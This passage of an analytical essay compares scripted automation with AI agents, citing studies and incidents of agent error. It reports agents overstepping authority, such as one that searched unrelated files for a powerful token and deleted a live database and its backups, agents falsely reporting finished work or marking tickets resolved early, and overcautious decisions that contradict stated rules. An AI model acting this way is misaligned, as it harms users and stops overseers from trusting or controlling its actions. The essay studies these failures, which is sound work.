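Knight had chances to catch the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't set them up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could halt trading. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to diagnose the problem while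 the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

The SEC identified the server missed during installation, the counter that had been moved and the year Knight should have retested it. It concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the incident. Tracing an error to its cause helps only if someone then looks for similar faults elsewhere, and the SEC criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to an earlier accident. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a live system. It fixed that system without checking whether others could send bad orders.

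### Scripts and agents on the same work

MiDAS and Knight show that rule-based automation can do great harm, but disasters are weak evidence of ordinary error rates. Researchers need to give a script and an agent the same cases to compare those rates.

In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) compared a conventional script with an agent that decided for itself where to click, using real medical records in Brazil. A breast specialist needed mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website, which listed them under inconsistent titles, along with duplicates and similarly named letters that she didn't want. The script and the agent each handled the same 69 patients twice, a week apart, and had to decide which of the listed documents to download.

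| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted reports missed | 0 of 142 | 5 of 142 |
| Unwanted or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 of 314 | 11 of 314 |
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The script was better on every measure and thirteen times as fast, but the accuracy gap is less stable than it looks. The reported differences between rounds imply that the agent made 12 errors in the first week and 4 in the second, while the script made 5 over both weeks, so the two were almost level in the second week. A bigger experiment might find a larger gap or none.

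The errors also differed in how easily the researchers could explain them. A web page can contain several frames, or pages within the page. The script sometimes chose the wrong frame because it gave priority to the largest, or tried to read one that was still loading. The developers found these problems in the logs and corrected the code, and the errors stopped. The agent missed 7% of the wanted reports in the first week and none in the second, on the same patients. The researchers left the explanation for future work.

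Three features of the test limit how far its results apply to agents in general. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, so the results don't describe the strongest agents available now. Much of the agent was also rule-based. It used the same coded filters for dates and keywords as the script, and a coded tool captured the reports. The website's layout didn't change during the test, which favored the script.

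An earlier comparison, *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025), did include a moving layout. It used three exercises from a website for robotic process automation competitions to compare scripts built with UiPath, a commercial tool, with Anthropic's computer-use agent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and operated a desktop by looking at screenshots.

| Task | Script: successful runs | Agent: successful runs | Time to build script | Time to prompt agent |
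|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy spreadsheet data into a form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 40 min | never succeeded |
| Watch a share price and report a fall below $70 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 38 min | 10 min |
| Read invoices and record the details | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 240 min | 15 min |

The script passed every time, even though the form rearranged its fields in every round, which should be hard for a script. The exercise is famous for its moving fields, so the developer could prepare for them, and spent about 15 minutes correcting how the script picked out elements on the page. The agent also found the right fields, but its software, a test version, froze before it could finish, so the failure is little evidence about the model's judgement. On the invoices, the agent sometimes opened a spreadsheet program for no reason, and the run then usually failed. The script succeeded in all ten invoice runs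 and the agent in six, but with so few runs the difference was not statistically significant.

The agent's main advantage was that it took less time to set up. The invoice script took four hours to build, although that included an hour spent learning about text recognition and another on a formatting mistake. The agent needed 15 minutes of prompting. For a job it runs twice a year, a shop might accept a few failed runs to save that time, provided somebody notices the failures.

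### When the surroundings change

Scripts should do worst when a website or policy changes and nobody has told the programmer. The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024), which includes interviews with managers at a hospital that had automated some of its insurance paperwork. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records software and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking the script, and the hospital eventually built a separate data connection to make the automation more reliable.

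A large company in the same study automated its invoice processing. Its script was right only 60% of the time at first and took six months of corrections to reach 95%. Two employees monitored it full time because a single bad invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Even so, five people working with the script could do work that had previously taken twenty. Both organisations decided against automating more work this way. This evidence comes from only two organisations, and the researchers were proposing a replacement for such scripts, so they had some incentive to emphasise the scripts' weaknesses.

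Their replacement, built on GPT-4, completed 40% of 30 web tasks with a written guide and 17% without one. The tasks didn't come from the hospital or the company, and the researchers chose them because an earlier GPT-4 agent had failed them, so the 40% can't be meaningfully compared with the script's 95%.

None of these studies ran a head-to-head test in which the interface or the policy changed midway without warning to either system's developers, and no other study seems to have done so. Schulz and colleagues say that they couldn't properly assess whether agents adapt better, and list more varied interfaces as a subject for future research. The claim that agents cope better with change is plausible, but it rests mostly on scripts' known fragility and on agents' ability to find a button that has moved.

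### Which of these errors an agent would avoid

An agent's clearest advantage is in cases that no rule covers, as long as it receives the relevant facts and its instructions allow it to use them. It can read the promise about the kettle, or a claimant's explanation that she misunderstood a question. It might also question suspicious input, such as a record in which a worker earns exactly the same amount before and after losing her job.

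If Michigan had told an obedient agent that silence proves fraud, the agent would have found fraud. The agency's staff worked from the same logic trees, although they were capable of judgement. An agent might instead object to the rule or ignore it, but an agent willing to ignore rules could also ignore good ones.

Agents run on ordinary software and can still fail because of its faults, as the frozen form-filling run shows. It is hard to say whether an agent would avoid errors caused by interacting rules. An agent watching Knight's router might have noticed that millions of orders were going out for 212 coming in, but a simple check comparing the two numbers would also have detected the mismatch. The SEC listed such a check among the controls that Knight lacked.

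An experiment that could settle the comparison for current models would need a job with written rules and many exceptions, such as refunds. One team would build a script and another an agent, with the same access to data and the same maintenance budget. Since most shops would send disputed cases to a person, a third arm should combine the script with a clerk. After a few weeks, the organisers would rearrange the website and later change the refund policy, without telling either team the dates. They would also include cases like the kettle, and people who couldn't see what either system had done would agree on the right answers in advance.

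The scoring would have to separate wrong actions from visible stops. A script that halts because it can't find a button causes delay, but one that clicks the wrong button and carries on may refuse hundreds of valid claims. The organisers should also record how long each team takes to notice an error, how long the team takes to fix it, and how many customers the error affects in the meantime. They should run each case several times, because the agent may decide it differently on another day.

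The test would have to be larger than the ones so far. Schulz and colleagues observed error rates of about 1.1% for the script and 3.5% for the agent. If those were the true rates, an experiment would need roughly 600 separate cases per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Their study had 228 cases, each run twice. If today's agents make fewer errors and the gap is smaller, the experiment could need many thousands of cases.

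## Mistakes that only an agent with discretion can make

If the refund script has a correct rule and correct inputs, it will make the right decision as long as nothing crashes. An agent with a sound policy, a complete record of the claim and working tools can still do the wrong thing, because it has no written procedure for deciding what to do from the policy and the record.

These mistakes take at least five forms. An agent may read the facts correctly but choose badly, state a rule and then make a decision that violates it, go beyond what the user allowed, report work it never did, or pursue an aim that matched the intended one only during training. The forms overlap, and the evidence for them ranges from large experiments to complaints on Reddit.

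### Reading the facts correctly and choosing wrongly

Suppose the shop settles the question about the kettle by adding a line to its policy that makes promises in the chat binding. The agent always answers correctly when asked when the kettle arrived, what the staff member promised and whether such promises bind the shop. But it refuses the refund when asked what to do about the claim.

Yubo Li, Ramayya Krishnan and Rema Padman of Carnegie Mellon University looked for this pattern in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, published in October 2026. They collected 19,663 moments at which an agent had to pick its next action from a list, in settings that included simulated households, cooking games, and airline and retail customer service. At each one, they asked a model for the next action and, separately, about facts such as whether the last action had worked or whether the policy permitted something.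 The model never saw its answer to one question while answering another.

They tested eighteen systems. Seventeen were fast models that pick an option in a single pass without writing out any reasoning. The other was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came at moments where the model had answered every factual question correctly. Four of the eighteen show the range:

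| System | Right action | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action wrong | Share of errors with facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 49% |
| JEV | 76.3% | 17.3% | 6.4% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.1% | 15.3% | 3.6% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.4% | 9.9% | 1.7% | 85% |

The share in the last column rises with accuracy, even though GPT-6.1 made a bad choice after correct reading at 9.9% of the moments, about half as often as Kev-9B. Misreadings fell even further, so bad choices make up more of GPT-6.1's remaining errors. Its share is as high as 85% because it rarely misread anything. It got every fact right at 94% of the moments, so if reading had no effect on choosing, about 94% of its errors would have followed correct reading. The actual share is lower because it chose wrongly about 30% of the time after misreading something and about 10% of the time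 otherwise.

Fourteen of the fast systems were accurate enough to compare. At 141 moments, all fourteen had every fact right but chose wrongly. No such moments would be expected by chance. GPT-6.1 chose correctly at only 40% of them. Six of the fourteen systems were versions of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which must account for some of the overlap, but the other eight came from several different sources.

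In the customer-service cases, the researchers also edited one field of a record so that the policy required a different action. In the shop example, this would mean changing the kettle's delivery date from 3 March to 29 March. The better systems nearly always reported the edited facts correctly, but most of them switched to the newly required action in only 22% to 72% of the matched cases. When they were told that a cooking game's rules differed from the usual ones, however, the strong systems followed the new rules 90% to 99% of the time. The models may cope much better with a change that is stated explicitly than with one they have to infer from a date in a record.

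On real tasks, the factual questions might have missed something that the decision depended on. To rule this out, the researchers generated 1,200 cases, each with four rules in order, a default action, and an instruction to apply the first rule whose condition held. JEV, a commercial model, chose correctly every time when it received a plain list of the facts. When the same facts were scattered through a history of events, it could report them almost perfectly but chose correctly only 79% of the time. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that no rule mentioned. A refund agent might make the first mistake by refunding a recalled heater although an earlier rule sends all heaters to staff, and the second by refusing a claim because the customer was rude.

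Ordinary code repaired most of these errors. The researchers asked each factual question separately and had a program apply the rules to the model's answers. This raised JEV's accuracy to 99.6% and brought three other models to between 96.5% and 100%. It worked because the rules were explicit. On the real tasks, even giving the models the correct answers to the factual questions added at most about seven percentage points, except for two systems that gained somewhat more. In the household simulation, JEV improved most, by 16 points, when it was told its next sub-goal, such as fetching an object before heating it, so part of its difficulty was planning.

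The study draws cautious conclusions from these results. A model that answers a question correctly may not use that fact when it chooses an action, and the study does not show what happened inside the model. The tests covered single decisions, so a running agent might have noticed a mistake and recovered. Most errors in the household simulation added at most one extra step. The answer key was also too strict. In the simulations, between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" actions were as good as the expected ones. In the cooking games, the same was true of 96% of the apparent errors GPT-6.1 made after reading correctly. The 53,382 decision faults counted across the fourteen fast systems must therefore include some good decisions.

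GPT-6.1 also did much better on the generated cases, where the diagnosis is clearest. It got 93% of the 1,200 cases right, and it had reported all the relevant facts correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors, or about 2% of all cases. The evidence for this kind of error is strong for fast models but much weaker for models that reason first.

A script with a correct condition can't read the facts correctly and then choose the wrong action. Once `days_since_order`, `unopened` and `price` have the right values, they determine which branch runs.

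### Stating a rule and deciding against it

Fast models leave no written reasoning to inspect, but poker-playing agents can be made to show their work. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em and write down two numbers and a rule before each move. Equity, e, is the player's estimated chance of winning the hand. Pot odds, o, measure the price of staying in:

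o = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

The rule was to fold if e < o, raise if e > o + 0.05, and otherwise call.

In one poker hand, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It copied out the rule, which required a raise because 0.42 was well above the threshold of 0.217. It then called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength".

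Wang could classify 653 of Haiku's departures from the reference play. About 38% came from poor estimates of equity and 29% were close calls. The other 218, or 33%, resembled the hand above, in that the model gave the right rule and plausible numbers, then made a decision that contradicted them. All but one of the 218 were more cautious than the rule. Bad arithmetic is an unlikely cause, because a model that couldn't compare two numbers would have erred in both directions. Wang then instructed the model to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of the hand, which cut these contradictions from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

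The models almost always carried out their stated decisions. Haiku's move differed from its stated decision in 0.7% of cases, so the error came earlier, between the reasoning and the decision.

Calling may sometimes have been good poker, because the rule was a simple stand-in for expert play. Even then, calling contradicted the rule, and a shop that sets a 30-day limit wants the agent to apply it whether or not 30 is the ideal number. The pattern also varies by model, which is a more serious limit. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which its developer trained to reason before answering, contradicted its own rule in only 3.1% of decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the main runs.

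Newer models still have trouble applying rules they have been given. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 240 problems from fields such as tax, procurement and database administration. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 60% even when given the exact rules and a map of how they depended on each other. The top score was 92% in tax and 32% in database administration. The facts were spread over several files and a typical problem involved about nine linked rules, so a model could lose points by overlooking a fact as well as by misapplying a rule. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model knew the rule and overrode it.

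In the shop, the agent might write that the policy allows refunds within 30 days, that the jumper came back unopened after 11 days, and that it cost $60, then refuse the refund because the customer has returned a lot of clothes lately. It can also make the opposite error and grant a refund that the policy forbids. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed runs by older OpenAI models and put both kinds of error, taking forbidden actions and wrongly blocking valid ones, in a separate category for rule violations.

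A script can't state one rule and follow another, because the computer executes the condition as written. A programmer's comment beside the code may be out of date, but the code still applies the same condition to every case. When an agent writes out a rule, it adds text to its own input. That text changes how likely each continuation is but rules none out, so the agent can state a rule and then break it.

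### Exceeding authority to finish a task

Someone can list in advance every operation that the refund script might perform, but an agent can combine a few general tools in ways that nobody listed. Suppose a customer deserves $240 for a faulty coffee machine, the agent is allowed to refund at most $200 per claim, and the payment tool checks only individual payments. The agent could get around this limit by sending two payments of $120.

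*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions into 286 tasks in a simulated workspace. Each task has criteria for completion and a list of actions the user hasn't authorised. The agent can always finish without taking an unauthorised action, but no technical barrier prevents it from taking one. In one task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and suggests consulting a forum. An agent posted the user's confidential code there from the user's own account, then came back with the correct fix.

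The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs that finished the task, so overstepping wasn't just a by-product of failure. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions planted in the workspace did (23.5% versus 17.6%).

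Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Asking may help, but agents that tend to ask may also be more careful in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from public reports of agents misbehaving and recreated the pressures involved, so their sample doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. They warn in their appendix that such reports may reflect what people document and share more than how agents usually behave.

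Each of the 648 tasks in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) was designed to tempt the agent with an unauthorised shortcut that looks useful, alongside a permitted route that takes some effort. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email has the contact details it needs, but it can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox for more. The most capable of the 13 models took a shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. Most of the tasks analysed could be completed without overstepping, since at least one run from a set of eight models did so on 86% of them.

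The weakest models overstepped least, largely because they did little. Llama 4 Maverick took a shortcut in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of the tasks. Capability doesn't determine the rate, though. Two Qwen models each completed about 92% of the tasks, but one overstepped in 43% of runs and the other in 61%. Like the rates Zhang and colleagues found, these are weak evidence of how often models overstep in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one of the planned shortcuts, and they describe the result as a stress test.

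The best-known real case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental companies. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reconstructs it from an interview with the founder, Jeremy Crane, and his post about it on X:

1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
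2. The agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an access token that would let it do this, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job.
4. The token allowed every operation that Railway's interface offered, including deleting volumes.
5. The agent sent the delete command. The volume had the same name in the test and live systems, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation.
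6. The command deleted the live database along with its backups. By Crane's account, the whole incident took nine seconds.

Rental companies lost reservations and new customer sign-ups. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway later helped recover the data and patched its safeguards. Crane said he had configured the agent with explicit safety rules. Nearly all the details come from Crane, who had reason to stress his suppliers' failings.

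Leveson would probably have recognized much of this. The token was too powerful, nobody had to confirm a deletion, and the backups disappeared with the data. According to a post on bubbles.town, PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains. An engineer running a script could have deleted the same volume by mistake, and a narrower token would have stopped either the engineer or the agent.

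The second and third steps are different. A maintenance script whose credential fails stops, or retries if someone has programmed it to. It won't search unrelated files for a stronger credential unless a programmer has written that step, and most programmers would notice that it was odd. The agent found its own way around the obstacle, and that ability is also why people use agents for jobs that scripts can't finish.

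### Reporting work that was not done

An agent tells the kettle's owner that $80 is on its way, but it never called the payment tool. The shop considers the claim settled, and nobody discovers the error until the customer checks her bank account.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found many complaints of this sort. They collected 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI, most of them about coding or running models. They read posts until they had 120 that described an agent mishandling delegated work, and drew up categories from those. A language model then searched larger samples for failures that didn't fit, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions until no new categories turned up. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

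The same model, used as a classifier, then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. When the researchers checked its results against human labels on 95 posts, nearly all the failures it found were real, but it missed about a third. The groups of failures are below, with the closest error that ordinary code can make.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Typical complaint | Nearest equivalent in a script |
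|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent ran on without making progress | An endless loop |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignored an instruction or left an approved plan | A wrongly coded instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reported something it hadn't done | A success message that checks nothing |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | It changed things outside the task | A step that someone wrote but shouldn't have |
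| Social norms | 6.8% | It was overconfident or flattering | None that is close |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It revealed customers' names | A data leak caused by a bug |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It passed the check without doing the job | A program tuned to a bad measure |

Some of agents' failures, such as endless loops and data leaks, are old problems. In about 10% of the failures, the agent reported work that it hadn't done. One agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that one of them hadn't really changed.

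These shares are poor estimates of how often each failure happens, since people post about what annoys or surprises them. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios for five of the categories. The categories participants had experienced most often were not the most common ones on Reddit.

The users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included false reports of completed work, bypassing security controls, and taking drastic action without asking.

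But both ratings are opinions, and nearly half came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. Those who had experienced it rated it less serious and easier to notice. Unfamiliar failures may seem more serious and harder to notice than they are, which would produce at least part of the correlation. There is better reason to believe that false reports are both serious and hard to notice, because the report is often the only thing the user reads.

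A script can also claim a success that never happened. If a programmer puts the line that sends "Refund paid" before the line that checks the bank's response, every rejected payment will produce a false message. Swapping the lines fixes this, because the script then sends the message only if the bank accepts the payment. An agent generates the text of its report, just as it generates the decision to call the payment tool. Both usually agree with the log because the log is part of the agent's input, but no condition forces them to.

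### Pursuing an aim that fitted only the training

Suppose the shop trains an agent on old disputes and rewards it for settling them fairly. In those disputes, customers who were owed money kept writing until they got it, so the messages always stopped when the dispute was settled fairly. The agent could have learned to pursue either a fair settlement or an end to the messages. In use, it politely refuses to pay a shy customer who is owed $80, and the customer gives up. If the agent had learned to end the messages, it would have competently pursued the wrong goal.

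In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an aim that matched the intended one only in training. The classic demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent still jumped over the obstacles expertly but ran past the coin to the end of the level. The error became rarer when they put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels.

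The CoinRun agent was a small network, and the researchers controlled both its training and its test. For current commercial models, outsiders know neither the full training data nor what the developers rewarded, so they can find only suggestive cases. One is in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, where GPT-6.1 was the most accurate of the eighteen systems overall but did comparatively poorly in customer service. The right next step there was often to make a change that the customer had just confirmed. In cases that called for an action like this, GPT-6.1 wrote back to the customer instead 16.7% of the time, against 2.8% to 7.0% for four other strong systems, and looked something up again another 5.3% of the time. These two habits accounted for 80% of its customer service errors, and the paper attributes both habits to a preference for caution.

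Checking with people may have worked well for the model in training but become a nuisance once the customer had agreed. Haiku may have learned to play poker timidly in a similar way. But nobody has shown which aim either model acquired, and the customer-service test counts some caution as an error even though a shop might welcome it.

One of the Reddit complaints describes a similar error with a different cause. A company measured its support agent on how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began to mark them as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything was fixed. The company had chosen the wrong measure, whereas the CoinRun agent learned a different goal even though its reward was correct. A related problem is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer only in its training data.

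Written rules can also rely on a bad proxy for what someone wants. Michigan's benefits system treated an unanswered questionnaire as a sign of fraud, but that proxy was written in its logic trees, where people could read and remove it. Nobody could have found the CoinRun agent's proxy by reading the reward, because the reward correctly specified the coin as the goal.

### Are these specification gaps under another name?

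A defender of the continuity view could reply that people failed to specify enough. The user should have told the agent to read the forum but not post on it, and Crane should have told his agent to use only the credentials it was given. The CoinRun researchers should have moved the coin around during training. If so, agents' errors are the familiar result of bad requirements.

The reply fits the ticket-closing agent, whose owners asked for the wrong thing, and it also explains much of the overstepping. Cao and colleagues define what an agent may do partly by "implicit professional norms", and reasonable people could disagree about whether an assistant drafting an email may look at earlier correspondence. In some of their runs, the agent would probably have stayed within bounds with one more sentence of instructions.

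A specification gap explains the PocketOS failure less well, assuming that Crane's safety rules were as explicit as he claims. Users who posted on Reddit also said that agents had ignored explicit instructions. Such cases account for 13% of the failures in MANDATE, although some of the instructions may have been less clear than the users thought. In CoinRun, the gap was in the training levels. It is fair to call that a specification gap, but doing so stretches the term from written statements to thousands of examples whose accidental regularities nobody has listed.

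Missing requirements don't explain the errors in which a model reads the situation correctly but chooses wrongly. The generated cases had explicit, ordered rules and exactly one right action, and the models could report every fact the rules needed. In the poker hands, Haiku had just written out the rule it then contradicted. The error rates are modest for the models that reason before answering, at about 2% of the generated cases for GPT-6.1 and 3% of the poker decisions for DeepSeek-Reasoner, and both tasks were artificial. Missing requirements probably don't explain false reports either, since few users would think of "don't say you have paid if you haven't" as a requirement they forgot to mention.

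Leveson's followers could also reply, more broadly, that the missing requirement belonged to the whole system, and that someone should have placed a check between the agent's choice and the bank. Adding such a check is often good advice. But by this argument every harmful mistake, including a human clerk's, reveals a missing requirement, so this argument can't distinguish agents from anything else.

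## How errors build up within one long task

A single wrong choice can spoil a whole task if everything after it depends on that choice. Suppose the shop asks its agent, at the end of each month, to go through the refunds one at a time and keep a running total for the accountant. The total comes out right only if the agent reads and adds every refund correctly. If a task has N necessary steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p however the others went, then

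P(all N steps right) = p^N

If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct falls below one half at 69 steps. An agent that handles 99% of refunds correctly would therefore get the monthly total wrong more often than right in months with 69 or more refunds.

Small gains in accuracy matter a great deal here. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

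H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, the task length H is about 7 steps when the per-step accuracy p is 0.9, 69 steps when p is 0.99, and 693 steps when p is 0.999. Each tenfold cut in the per-step error rate makes the manageable task about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that, for this reason, benchmarks made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is.

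The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that its chance of making one stays the same throughout. Neither assumption holds in general. An agent may notice that its total disagrees with the bank statement and go back to fix the error. If it repaired nine in ten of its errors in time, a 1% error rate would have the same effect as a 0.1% rate, and the halfway point would move from 69 steps to 693. But an error can also make the next one more likely, for instance by leaving a false statement in the text that the agent reads at every later step.

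### When one error makes the next more likely

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses agents that learn by copying an expert's actions. Such an agent trains only on situations the expert encountered. Its own mistakes can cause distribution shift by taking it into situations the expert never met, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from what it trained on.

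In a simple version, the agent errs with probability ε at each step while its surroundings are familiar, and after its first error it gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of T steps, an error at the first step costs T wrong steps, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on. When errors are rare, the expected number of wrong steps is about

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of 1%, a 20-step task contains about 2 wrong steps on average and a 40-step task about 7. If one error had no effect on the next, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

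Ross and Bagnell's general result is that if each step costs at most 1, copying adds at most T²ε to the expert's expected cost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes this limit as the smaller of T and εT², since no more than T steps can go wrong. It attributes the T² growth to an "inability to get back on track".

Some tasks do produce this quadratic growth, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows when an agent can avoid it. Suppose the expert could take over after any of the agent's mistakes and recover at an extra cost of at most u. The added cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the agent's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. If u stays small, the added cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. u is small for a wrong running total, which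 someone can recompute, and very large for a deleted database with no backup. To reduce errors in unfamiliar situations, Ross and colleagues let the agent act during training, asked the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, and trained it on the answers.

The quadratic limit is a worst case and a poor forecast for any particular agent, since later work found that plain copying can do better. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the gap between the copying agent and the expert can grow only in proportion to task length, even when the agent cannot consult the expert during training. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the model can match that behaviour, and that one set of learned parameters is used for all steps. It also assumes a training score based on the logarithm of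 the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert, as a share of the total reward available, did not widen as the task got longer.

Language models are first trained to imitate human writing. Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's own mistakes lead it to make more, using a task much like the shop's running total. The model received a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to the total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its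 runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

Longer text is harder for a model to use, whatever it contains, so Sinha and colleagues had to separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models being trained to continue text in the likeliest way, which makes another mistake more likely when the history is full of them.

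Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. They had received further training that rewarded success, and they worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers, either of which could explain this. Telling models to check their previous totals gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Showing them only the most recent turns worked better, but this suits only tasks where older turns no longer matter.

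Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three more realistic agent tests, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it. This is much weaker evidence than the controlled test, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its earlier error or may find the same thing hard each time.

The effect also doesn't change p^N. In that model the first error ruins the task, so later errors can't lower the success rate. Self-conditioning matters when errors can be repaired, because it makes recovery less likely, and when the harm depends on how many steps go wrong.

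### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

If recovery outweighs the build-up of errors, the hazard rate should fall as a task goes on. Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that gave agents 170 tasks, largely in software, and recorded how long people needed for each. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate is constant, so that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon T₅₀ as its half-life:

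S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People did better on long tasks than this constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate below 1% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of differing ability.

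In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises over the task if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

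| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success rate on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard therefore improves the odds of success on long tasks but makes high reliability harder to achieve on short ones. Ord also warned that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. The data aren't sufficient to tell which curve is right at that level of reliability.

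Both of Ord's readings treat a set of different tasks as if it were one task observed over time. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure in each hour of work, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
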